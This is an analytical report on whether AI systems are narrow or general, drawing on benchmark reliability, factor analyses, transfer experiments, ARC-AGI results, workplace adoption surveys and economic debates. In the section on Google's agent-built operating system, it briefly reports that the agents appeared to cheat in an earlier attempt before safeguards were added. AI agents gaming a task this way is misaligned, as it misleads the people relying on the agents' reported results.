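METR's best-known time horizons are for 50% success, and a model's horizon can be much shorter at a higher success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its horizon at 80% was only 27 minutes, which The Decoder notes was about the same as for older models.

METR's curve can also be used to estimate the horizon at even higher success rates. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that k is about 0.58, which puts its 95% horizon at roughly two minutes. This extrapolation is rough, because a few faulty tasks that no model can pass would pull the curve down, and they matter most at high success rates. But it gives some support to *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, in which the AI critic Marcus calls 50% a low bar and says the central problem with generative AI is reliability. He adds that a 16-hour horizon in software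 doesn't mean a model can do most of the things a person can do in 16 hours.

Reliability matters for generality because the number of tasks a system can do depends on how often it has to succeed. Opus 4.5 could do many jobs that take an afternoon if a 50% success rate were enough, but little beyond short tasks if it had to succeed 95% of the time. Errors also build up when one task depends on another. If a job has ten steps and nobody corrects mistakes along the way, 80% reliability at each step gives an 11% chance of finishing correctly, while 99% gives about 90%.

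A 50% success rate is still useful when the work is easy to check. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and ask for another attempt. It is much less useful for work like a legal opinion, where finding a mistake may take as long as writing the opinion. People also fail at some five-hour tasks, so the fair comparison is with skilled people on the same tasks, whose success rate is well short of 100% for many long jobs.

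Some newer tests measure consistency directly. One test of spreadsheet and report analysis gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly on all five independent attempts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports a score of 62.5%, according to OpenAI, for the model the company released on 17 November 2026. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on any one attempt would score only about 59% under this rule.

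## Tests of whether ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks

A language model can set records in mathematics, coding and science because training in one field may have made it better at the others, or because its developer may have trained it in each field separately. The scores would look much the same either way. But in the second case the model is closer to a large bundle of narrow systems, and it should fail at tasks its developer left out of the training.

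### One factor behind many scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general ability explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers look for such an ability with factor analysis, which finds the smallest number of hidden quantities, or factors, that could produce the correlations between tests.

The arithmetic is easy in a simple case. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, one number per test-taker can account for this share of the differences in scores:

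share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With 12 unrelated tests, the share is 8%, or one test's worth. Among people, the average correlation between tests is usually between 0.45 and 0.50, which gives a share of about half. An average correlation of 0.73 gives 75%.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics had an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 language models. A general factor explained 66% of the variance (the differences in scores). It would have explained 75% if their method had not credited some of the overlap to a second factor for knowledge and reading. In people, a general factor usually explains 40 to 50%. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the figure is higher for models because the models' tests were more reliable than human ones and less varied,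 since none tested spatial ability.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) got a less unified result from 29 older models and 27 tasks. They needed three factors to explain the scores, which they interpret as reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so a change that helps one ability may harm another. The researchers acknowledge that the statistical fit was poor because there were so few models.

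Later studies mostly found one dominant dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single component captured about half the variance in the data behind its capabilities index. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a much higher share for a small set of well-known tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard on which four of the 12 tests imitate paid work. Scores on those four correlated with scores on the academic tests and didn't form a separate factor.

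| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half by the first component |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| Zhu | 96 versions | 12 | 79% by the first component |

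The methods differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. Epoch AI also found that models' rankings on tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlate almost as strongly as their rankings on tests from the same category. The median correlation was 0.68 across categories and 0.79 within them.

### Why a common factor may only reflect scale

Correlations this strong rule out the possibility that each language model is a specialist, like Deep Blue, which could only play chess. If they were specialists, one might lead in mathematics but be very bad at reading, and scores on different tests would hardly correlate.

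But a general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how any one of them works. Rich schools may beat poor ones at football, chess and music. A factor analysis of the schools' results would then show a strong general factor, even if playing football had not made anyone better at chess.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor on one large leaderboard appears to be a proxy for scale, meaning the size of the model and the amount of training. According to Zhu, controlling for scale in that data cut the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

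Developers mostly don't publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor, and adjusting for it lowers that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points and reports the prediction as failed, because the fall was 14.9. A similar adjustment in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* lowers the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

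A large common factor therefore remains, but it doesn't show that ability carries over, because a company that spends heavily on one skill usually spends on the others too. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the factor, "deep" and "contingent", which would produce about the same benchmark scores. In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, each skill needs its own work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

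Epoch AI named the second component of its data "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Those models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This slightly favours the contingent case, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models hadn't become exceptional at mathematics as a result. However, the component was only borderline significant, and Claude Fable 5 later did very well on FrontierMath, although its score doesn't show how much of that came from training aimed at mathematics.

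Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. If all the models score zero on a test, their scores don't vary, so the test contributes nothing to the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing new memories in the ten-domain assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. A group of such models could show a perfect general factor even though none of them could store new memories, which every child can do.

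### Training on one subject and testing on another

Experiments are better suited to the question. Researchers train a model further on one subject and compare its scores on other subjects before and after. For the training, they mostly use either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and the training rewards those that score well.

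*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models, all strong at mathematics, on tasks that included coding, planning and conversation. Some models had carried their gains in mathematics over to other fields and some hadn't.

The training method explains part of the difference. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared models trained only on mathematics. Imitation training sharply improved a few of their other skills but left others worse than before. Reinforcement learning harmed other skills less, though its gains outside mathematics were limited. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. They improved on four standard tests outside the training data during the reinforcement stage, not the imitation stage. Those tests were also mostly in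 mathematics, so the skill had carried over only to fairly similar tasks.

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used identical mathematical data to train models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other declined. Adding code to Qwen3's training improved its coding, but not everything else. Training by imitation made Gemma 3 worse on all the tasks outside mathematics, while Qwen3 improved in knowledge and planning and got worse on the rest. The same training can evidently help one model and harm another, so a result from a single model is weak evidence about models in general.

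Transfer also works better in some directions than in others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in four domains and tested each in the other three. Nine of the 12 combinations improved on the original model, as measured by statistical bounds on accuracy rather than plain scores. Mathematics was the most useful domain to train on, but training in the other domains either did not improve performance in mathematics or made it worse. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered mathematics performance by about four points.

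*When Domains Interact* (2026) found nearly the opposite. A small Qwen3 model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whichever of four subjects it trained on, including puzzles. Its logic and puzzle scores barely changed unless it trained on logic and puzzles. Since the mathematics gain was much the same for every subject, the most likely explanation is that the model had already learned the mathematics from its original training text and needed only some practice at answering questions. If so, the result isn't evidence that skill at puzzles carries over to mathematics.

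The claim about narrow AI depends most on whether ability carries over from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that need judgement, because the fastest recent progress has been in mathematics and programming. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this and the reverse. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But training with an automatic checker soon stopped helping with open-ended requests, whatever the subject. If this holds for larger models, rapid progress on checkable problems won't produce good judgement by itself. The experiments covered only single replies, and each took 20 to 27 hours of computing on a graphics chip, far less than leading companies use.

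A more encouraging result comes from a much more capable model. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks that required it to carry out work, not just answer a question. The model then improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. Four of the six came out after the researchers had collected the training data, and two of the six used harnesses the model had never trained with. The biggest gain needs some caution because it was a rise from one to five on only 20 long building tasks. The paper argues that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and that training gave it "a way of finishing work" that carried over to the new tasks.

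Such habits could be useful outside programming, in any job that requires persistence and checking one's results. The six benchmarks don't test this, though, because they closely resemble the training tasks. Most of the successful transfer in these experiments was also to similar tasks, and transfer to distant ones was much less reliable. This is more transfer than one would expect on the boom-only reading, but it falls short of the skill at unfamiliar tasks that the precursor reading requires. Leading companies train their models on a far wider range of subjects than any of these studies did, and that variety may increase transfer.

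### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Another approach is to give finished models tasks they are unlikely to have seen. The ARC-AGI series is designed to do this. Chollet began it in 2019 to test his idea of intelligence as efficient learning.

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule such as "fill every closed shape with yellow" turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules, which may interact or depend on context. ARC-AGI-3 replaces this format with an unfamiliar interactive environment and gives no instructions in words, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The system has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions.

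The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has published these results:

| Test | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Solve most puzzles | Early version of o3: 76% (December 2024); Claude Opus 5: 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Average of 60%; at least two people solved every puzzle | o3: about 3% (spring 2025); GPT-5.2 Pro: about 54% (December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Can solve every environment | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% (March 2026); Claude Opus 5: 30.2% (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% (September 2026) |

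Each new version tests whether skill at the old puzzles carries over to unfamiliar ones. Models' scores fell almost to zero both times, while people started well, so the models' skill at the old puzzles was not a general ability to learn. In July 2026, the same Claude model that had nearly mastered the first version still scored less than a third of the maximum on version three.

On the other hand, scores have recovered faster after each new test. The first test lasted about five years before any model did well. Models passed 50% on the second within nine months, and on the third within six. It is harder to call a system narrow when it needs a few months of work for each new kind of problem than when it needs years. Outsiders can't tell from the scores how much of the recovery came from better general learning and how much from companies training models on similar games, and companies don't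 publish their training data.

### Two scores for the same model

On the day of its release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's system. People who want to show that general AI has arrived quote the higher figure, and sceptics quote the lower one.

The difference comes from what the model can keep between moves. Astra reasons before it acts, and playing a game takes many separate requests. According to AGI Society, the adapted harness preserves OpenAI's "reasoning state" from one request to the next. The standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, does not. A model using the standard harness is a little like a person in a maze who forgets their plan after each step but has a record of where they have been.

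The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. It is about twice Claude Opus 5's figure under the same conditions. But it doesn't measure only the model, because a neutral harness can suit one company's design better than another's.

The 99.9% figure measures what Astra can do when it runs as OpenAI intended. It is arguably the more relevant figure for judging whether the system is narrow, since nobody expects a person to discard their thoughts between moves. It also shows that Astra's losses under the standard harness had little to do with being unable to understand the games, because the model could work out nearly all of them once it could keep its train of thought. But part of the credit belongs to OpenAI's software, so it would be unfair to compare the figure with another model's score on the standard harness.

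The ARC Prize Foundation also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that Astra isn't narrow in the way Deep Blue was, because Deep Blue couldn't efficiently work out the goal of an unfamiliar game. However, the foundation warns that mastering the test doesn't prove that a system is general AI. The games give quick feedback and always have a solution, while many problems in ordinary life have neither.

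OpenAI's other results for Astra are a good reason for that caution. AGI Society lists 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, so Astra's near-perfect scores on new games and hard mathematics haven't carried over to these tests. AGI Society also reports that OpenAI's proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow came from a different and more capable internal model. Generality has to belong to a single system, though people tend to add up everything that a company's systems have done.

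### Uneven profiles

A profile of separate abilities shows more about such gaps than a list of scores does. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, illustrate the difference with a high jumper. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict what will happen at any height, but a success rate of 85% is of little use unless we also know how high the bar was.

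To find the equivalent of that height for AI, Prunty and colleagues chose 18 abilities, covering memory, control of attention and planning, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. A language model, following rules that experts had written, rated existing test questions from 0 to 5 on how much they demanded of each ability. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, and only a small minority could meet a level 5 demand. Prunty and colleagues then used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the level at which each of six AI systems began to fail.

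Scores varied more from one ability to another than from one family of models to another, so systems from different companies had fairly similar strengths and weaknesses. This fits the idea that the uneven profile comes from how developers build language models in general. It also means that a customer can't necessarily avoid a weakness by switching supplier.

Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees in six fields of work which abilities their tasks required, and the answers converged on a shared core. A gap in that core is more serious because it would affect many jobs at once. However, the study's suitability scores weight each ability by its importance without checking whether a system meets a minimum level, so a system could look suitable for a job and still fall short on an ability the job requires.

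*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) shows one of these gaps in detail. The researchers found the usual general factor in the benchmark scores of 156 models, then gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model looks for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid boxes that can't contain any. In another, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the third, it has to find the missing piece of a pattern.

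The best models matched or beat people when the tests came as text, but did worse when the same kinds of test came as pictures. On the search for tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images alone and 0.99 after the researchers added a text description that gave no new information about the game. People did about equally well either way. The human groups had only nine to 11 members, but the contrast is large enough to matter. GPT-5 could plan the search and could read pictures in other settings, but it couldn't reliably do both at once.

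GPT-5 scored zero for "adaptation" in the ten-domain assessment, yet Haznitrama and colleagues found that models were strongest at sorting cards, which is much the same task. Two tests of supposedly the same ability can give very different results, so one test isn't enough to establish a gap in a model's profile.

### Learning after training and lasting memory

Critics most often say that models lack lasting memory and the ability to learn after training. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed after release. Whatever a user explains in a conversation goes into the model's context, the text it can take in at one time, and does not change the model itself.

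Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for a set of abilities that people have, including remembering the gist of a film, repeating a procedure learned last week, and continuing to apply a correction without another reminder. But companies have since put a lot of work into software that saves and retrieves information between sessions.

The usual reply is that this software can supply what the model lacks, through tools, saved notes and long contexts. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for this over short periods. Preserving earlier reasoning raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9% without changing the model's parameters.

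Models can fail even when they don't have to remember anything themselves. In the token search, Haznitrama and colleagues gave every model a complete record of its previous moves. People with the same help scored 0.98, up from 0.90 when they had to rely on memory. Several models still dropped to nearly zero on the hardest picture version because they couldn't use the information in the record.

Developers can train models to make better use of new material. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model practised finding and applying what it needed from mathematics textbooks. It improved by 4.5 points at reasoning with unfamiliar specialist knowledge and by 1.2 points at applying new systems of rules. The benefit didn't extend to following set procedures, perhaps because proving theorems gives little practice in obeying detailed instructions.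 Models that trained with a fixed selection of reading material, instead of looking things up themselves, did worse than the original model on one test of finding information. The skill of learning from a text therefore partly carries over, so the objection about learning is weaker than it first appears.

But a model that learns from its context has to relearn each time. Notes can hold facts and instructions, but much of what people learn at work is hard to write down, such as which complaints to take seriously or when a set of accounts looks wrong. An accountant who has checked a thousand invoices has become better at it, and doesn't need to reread them to check the next one. Even a near-perfect score on short games doesn't show whether saved text can replace that kind of learning. Researchers would need to follow one system through months of related work and see whether it improved.

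## What use in workplaces and the economy shows

If many companies used AI to do an accountant's whole job, including the parts learned from experience, it would be hard to keep calling the systems narrow. When companies use AI only for separate tasks, such as matching invoices to payments, the evidence is harder to interpret, because they might be using a narrow system or a general one that they don't yet trust.

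The three readings of the present lead to somewhat different expectations. On the boom-only reading, AI should remain a set of tools, and the gain from each tool should level off. On the precursor reading, companies should be using tools now, but the part of each job that needs a person should be shrinking. On the already-general reading, companies should be using the same model in unrelated departments. If that model isn't replacing whole workers, the reason should be something such as mediocre skill or slow employers, rather than narrowness.

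### How far AI has spread

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms whether they have used AI. Between 17% and 20% of firms were using it from December 2025 to May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months (US Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Large firms use AI more than small ones, so weighting firms by number of employees raised the figure for last winter from 18% to 32% (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026).

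These figures aren't directly comparable with older ones because the survey question changed. The bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot to write job adverts could have answered no in October and yes in December. Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, warns against reading the jump between the two versions as growth. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that before the change, the share of firms using AI had risen by 68% in a year. At that rate, the share doubles about every 16 months, which is much slower than the growth of METR's time horizons.

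*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher figure from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, while most American firms are tiny.

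| Source | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | December 2025 to May 2026 | Firms that used AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| Bonney and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen | November 2025 | Individuals who use generative AI for work | About 41% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May to June 2026 | Respondents whose organisations use AI regularly in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

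AI use is booming by any of these measures, but its rapid spread is weak evidence about how general the systems are. Spreadsheet programs reached almost every office without becoming any less specialised, and a general system could spread slowly if it cost too much or if the law kept it out of most jobs. All three readings predict that many firms will use AI, so the number of firms that do is little help in choosing between them.

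The kind of AI that companies use is a little more informative. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots, more than for any other type of AI, including specialised tools. This counts against describing the boom as one of narrow systems, unless "narrow" covers chatbots too. But the survey doesn't show what people do with the chatbots, and an office could use a very broad model only to edit emails.

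The number of users also overstates how much people use AI. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures date from 2025 or earlier, so use may well be heavier now.

### Agents, profits and jobs

Agents are the products closest to a substitute for a worker, because they plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. Many people expected them to take over jobs in 2025. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport says they failed to do so and asks readers to judge AI by what it does now, not by what someone believes it might do.

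Use of agents has grown since then, mostly in big companies. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of organisations scaling agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026 among those with revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. But no more than 12% of respondents' organisations had scaled agents in any single business function. Scaling was most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Companies that have scaled agents have usually done so in only a few functions, so they seem to be using them more as specialised tools than as general staff.

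The effect on profit has hardly changed. In both years, about 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its effect significant, while 80% said AI had increased their own productivity. These figures are all self-reported estimates, and workers often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

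Low profits from AI are also weaker evidence of its low ability than they seem. If every law firm can draft contracts in half the time, competition may force them to pass the whole saving on to clients, and they will earn no more than before. AI also costs money to run, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of it.

Job numbers are a more direct test of whether AI is replacing workers. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year. About half that share now say it did, yet 39% expect cuts in the coming year. Executives evidently expect AI to replace people faster than it does, though cuts at roughly one organisation in six would still be significant.

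National figures showed little sign of mass replacement of workers by AI in spring 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who pointed out that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. National averages can hide losses in particular groups, such as young people looking for a first job. Employment can also rise in an occupation that AI has transformed. For example, if AI makes software cheaper, customers may order more of it, which can
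 increase the demand for programmers.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He chose to measure productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026.

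The company was an unusually good place for AI to succeed. It paid for commercial coding tools without limiting anyone's use, and software is the field in which AI agents have improved most. He and his colleagues therefore treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Output did roughly double. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But other things changed at the company over the same months, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and set that change against the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their preferred model amounts to

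log(pull requests) = developer's baseline + month effect + 0.11 × (uses AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

The 0.11 means that output jumps by about 12% when a developer starts using AI. The last term is a gain that builds up with use. Because this term is logarithmic, later gains come slowly, and doubling the number of lines that AI has written for a developer adds only 0.017, or less than 2%. At the level of use in April 2026, the two AI terms added up to 0.38, which means AI had raised output by about 46% (e^0.38 ≈ 1.46).

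The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% increase wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think these methods attribute some of AI's effect to the passage of time. Earlier studies they cite found effects ranging from a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers to speedups of 21% to 56% on isolated tasks.

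The developers don't seem to have reached the target by gaming it. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if they had simply split their work into more pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Developers worked about one extra day a month, but that accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. If AI had been doing 90% of each developer's job, and developers had worked the same hours as before, output could have risen tenfold. It rose 46%, which means each pull request still took about two thirds as much human time as before, or somewhat less for the same amount of code, since pull requests had become larger. Writing code was only part of the job, and people's time still limited how much the company could finish.

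Some of that time went into checking. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company handed much of the work to automated reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Reversals of earlier changes didn't become more common, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show how easy the code will be to maintain.

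This partly fits the precursor reading, because AI moved from writing code into reviewing it and the human share of the work shrank. But the change happened within a single occupation, and we can't tell from it whether a similar change would follow in other parts of the company, such as sales. The bills also look like spending on a tool. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool. If an engineer costs an employer $15,000 a month, that is about 6% of the engineer's cost.

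### An operating system for $916

Ordinary jobs come with an open-ended goal and no answer key, so some developers now give AI a large project and report how far it gets. For example, Google announced in May 2026 that a few dozen AI agents working together had built an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, from a single prompt. Google said this cost $916.92.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with several colleagues and found that the "single prompt" had grown to many thousands of lines. Google's software also included a way to kill and restart agents that got stuck. The agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier attempt, and the team then added safeguards and ran the project again. Google didn't make clear how many retries the final run needed or what would have counted as human help.

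Students often build simple operating systems as course projects, and many finished ones are online. Google did not report checking whether the agents had copied them, and it released neither the prompt nor the code, so nobody outside the company could check. Kapoor and Narayanan still count the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused.

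The length of the prompt matters most for the question of narrowness. In Google's project, people had decided what to build and had apparently specified much of it before the agents started. The project is an impressive example of a long task, but it isn't a job, which also involves working out what needs to be done. Someone who runs a café, for example, has to notice that customers have stopped buying the soup and decide what to do about it.

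### Slow effects and fast progress

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think AI's slow effect on the economy is to be expected even if AI is improving quickly. They set out this view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades, according to a summary of the essay by Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

They divide the path from a new ability to its economic effect into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as the language model. A company then turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals learn to use the product, and finally organisations and laws adapt to it. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and a better model speeds up only some stages. For example, if a hospital needs a doctor's signature before it can act on a diagnosis, it will still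 need the doctor when the model becomes twice as accurate.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add in a guide to the essay that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but the users may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, although the models had improved a lot.

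If this is right, slow effects aren't evidence that AI is narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Test scores therefore can't easily refute the view, but evidence about use could. If whole occupations adopted AI within a year or two of its becoming able to do the work, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the limits on how fast people can adopt it. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

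Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* also argues, more boldly, that each advance in AI will have to wait until people have widely deployed the one before, because developers need feedback from real use. Recent progress in mathematics is a problem for this claim, since models mastered the hardest FrontierMath problems within a year without such feedback. The claim is more plausible for work such as managing a building site, where no computer can check the result and most of the lessons come from doing the job. Second Thoughts mentions that skills learned in coding might carry over to such work and reduce the need for feedback, but the experiments on transfer give that idea only limited support.

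### Whether a general worker would spread faster than a tool

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, thinks slow adoption is an excuse. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a truly human-like AI would spread through companies faster than new employees do, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring a person is also risky because it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas a company could copy an AI worker that had already proved itself.

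Patel borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes's *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*. Skilled and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately, without waiting decades for companies to reorganise around them. A general AI could do whatever they do. He concludes that if today's models need years of adaptation before they are useful, it is because they lack abilities that people have.

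Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thinks this reply misses the point, because human workers are valuable precisely because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their work. Those parts differ between laboratories and even from day to day.

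Patel also compares the revenue of AI companies with the wages of knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He put the revenue at about a ten-thousandth of those wages. It has grown a great deal since he wrote, but even a hundredfold rise from his figure would bring it to only about 1% of them. The comparison is rough because a machine that did the same work would probably cost much less than the wages it replaced.

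The comparison with immigrants works well against lazy appeals to slow adoption, but it leaves out how much of the economy is already set up for people. An immigrant can sign a contract, be sued and lose a licence. Immigrants also have to wait where the rules don't recognise their qualifications. A foreign surgeon may spend years requalifying despite being just as good at surgery as local surgeons. An AI system faces that kind of barrier in many professions at once.

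Patel's argument is evidence that current models can't replace a skilled worker, but it is weaker evidence that they are narrow, because a broad system can also fall short of a skilled worker. For example, hardly any company would hire an "emerging AGI", the lowest level of AGI on the scale of Morris and colleagues, as an accountant. A broad model could also be too unreliable to do a job. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

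The software company's experience partly supports both sides. The company had removed the usual obstacles of cost and permission, yet AI still didn't replace its developers, which is what Patel would predict. But much of the gain came only as developers built up experience with the tools, the kind of learning curve Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

The age of the code mattered too. Using AI raised developers' output by about 44% in collections of code that the company had started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and that smaller gain could have been due to chance. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the tools did worse in old code because the surroundings hadn't adapted to them. Patel could answer that a good engineer learns her way around old code in a few months, and that a model which can't do so lacks the ability to learn on the job. If the gain in old code catches up while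 the models stay the same, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor. Patel would expect it to catch up only once models can learn on the job. The study by He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of adaptation from that of better models, because the company started using AI more heavily just as better models came out.

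## Whether narrow progress leads to general AI

A coding tool that raises output at an ordinary software company can also raise it at the companies that build AI. Narrow systems could therefore help to produce general ones even if their own skills never carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Developers could also combine many narrow systems until together they cover almost everything, or companies could spend the money from narrow products on building something broader. Each of these three routes requires several steps and fails if any one of them does.

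### Combining many services

General intelligence doesn't have to belong to one machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world in which AI systems perform tasks as services, and a growing number of these services gradually automate what people do. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program fits this definition, but an AI that pursued an open-ended goal indefinitely would not.

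For this route to work, developers first have to build services for many tasks. Something then has to divide an unfamiliar problem into tasks and send each one to a suitable service. When no suitable service exists, the collection has to create one. Without that last step, the collection would not be general, however large it was. Drexler thought the step was achievable because AI development itself consists of tasks that services could take over.

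Developers are building many services, as the lists of biology models and medical devices show. But specialised systems have multiplied mainly where large datasets already existed, and most of the small tasks in an ordinary job have none.

Coordinating the services is the step most likely to fail. A thousand services form about 500,000 possible pairs, so nobody could specify in advance how every service should use the results of every other. A coordinating program would have to work out what the user wants, detect when a service has returned nonsense and change the plan. A program that could do all this for any problem would already have much of the general ability that the services were supposed to replace.

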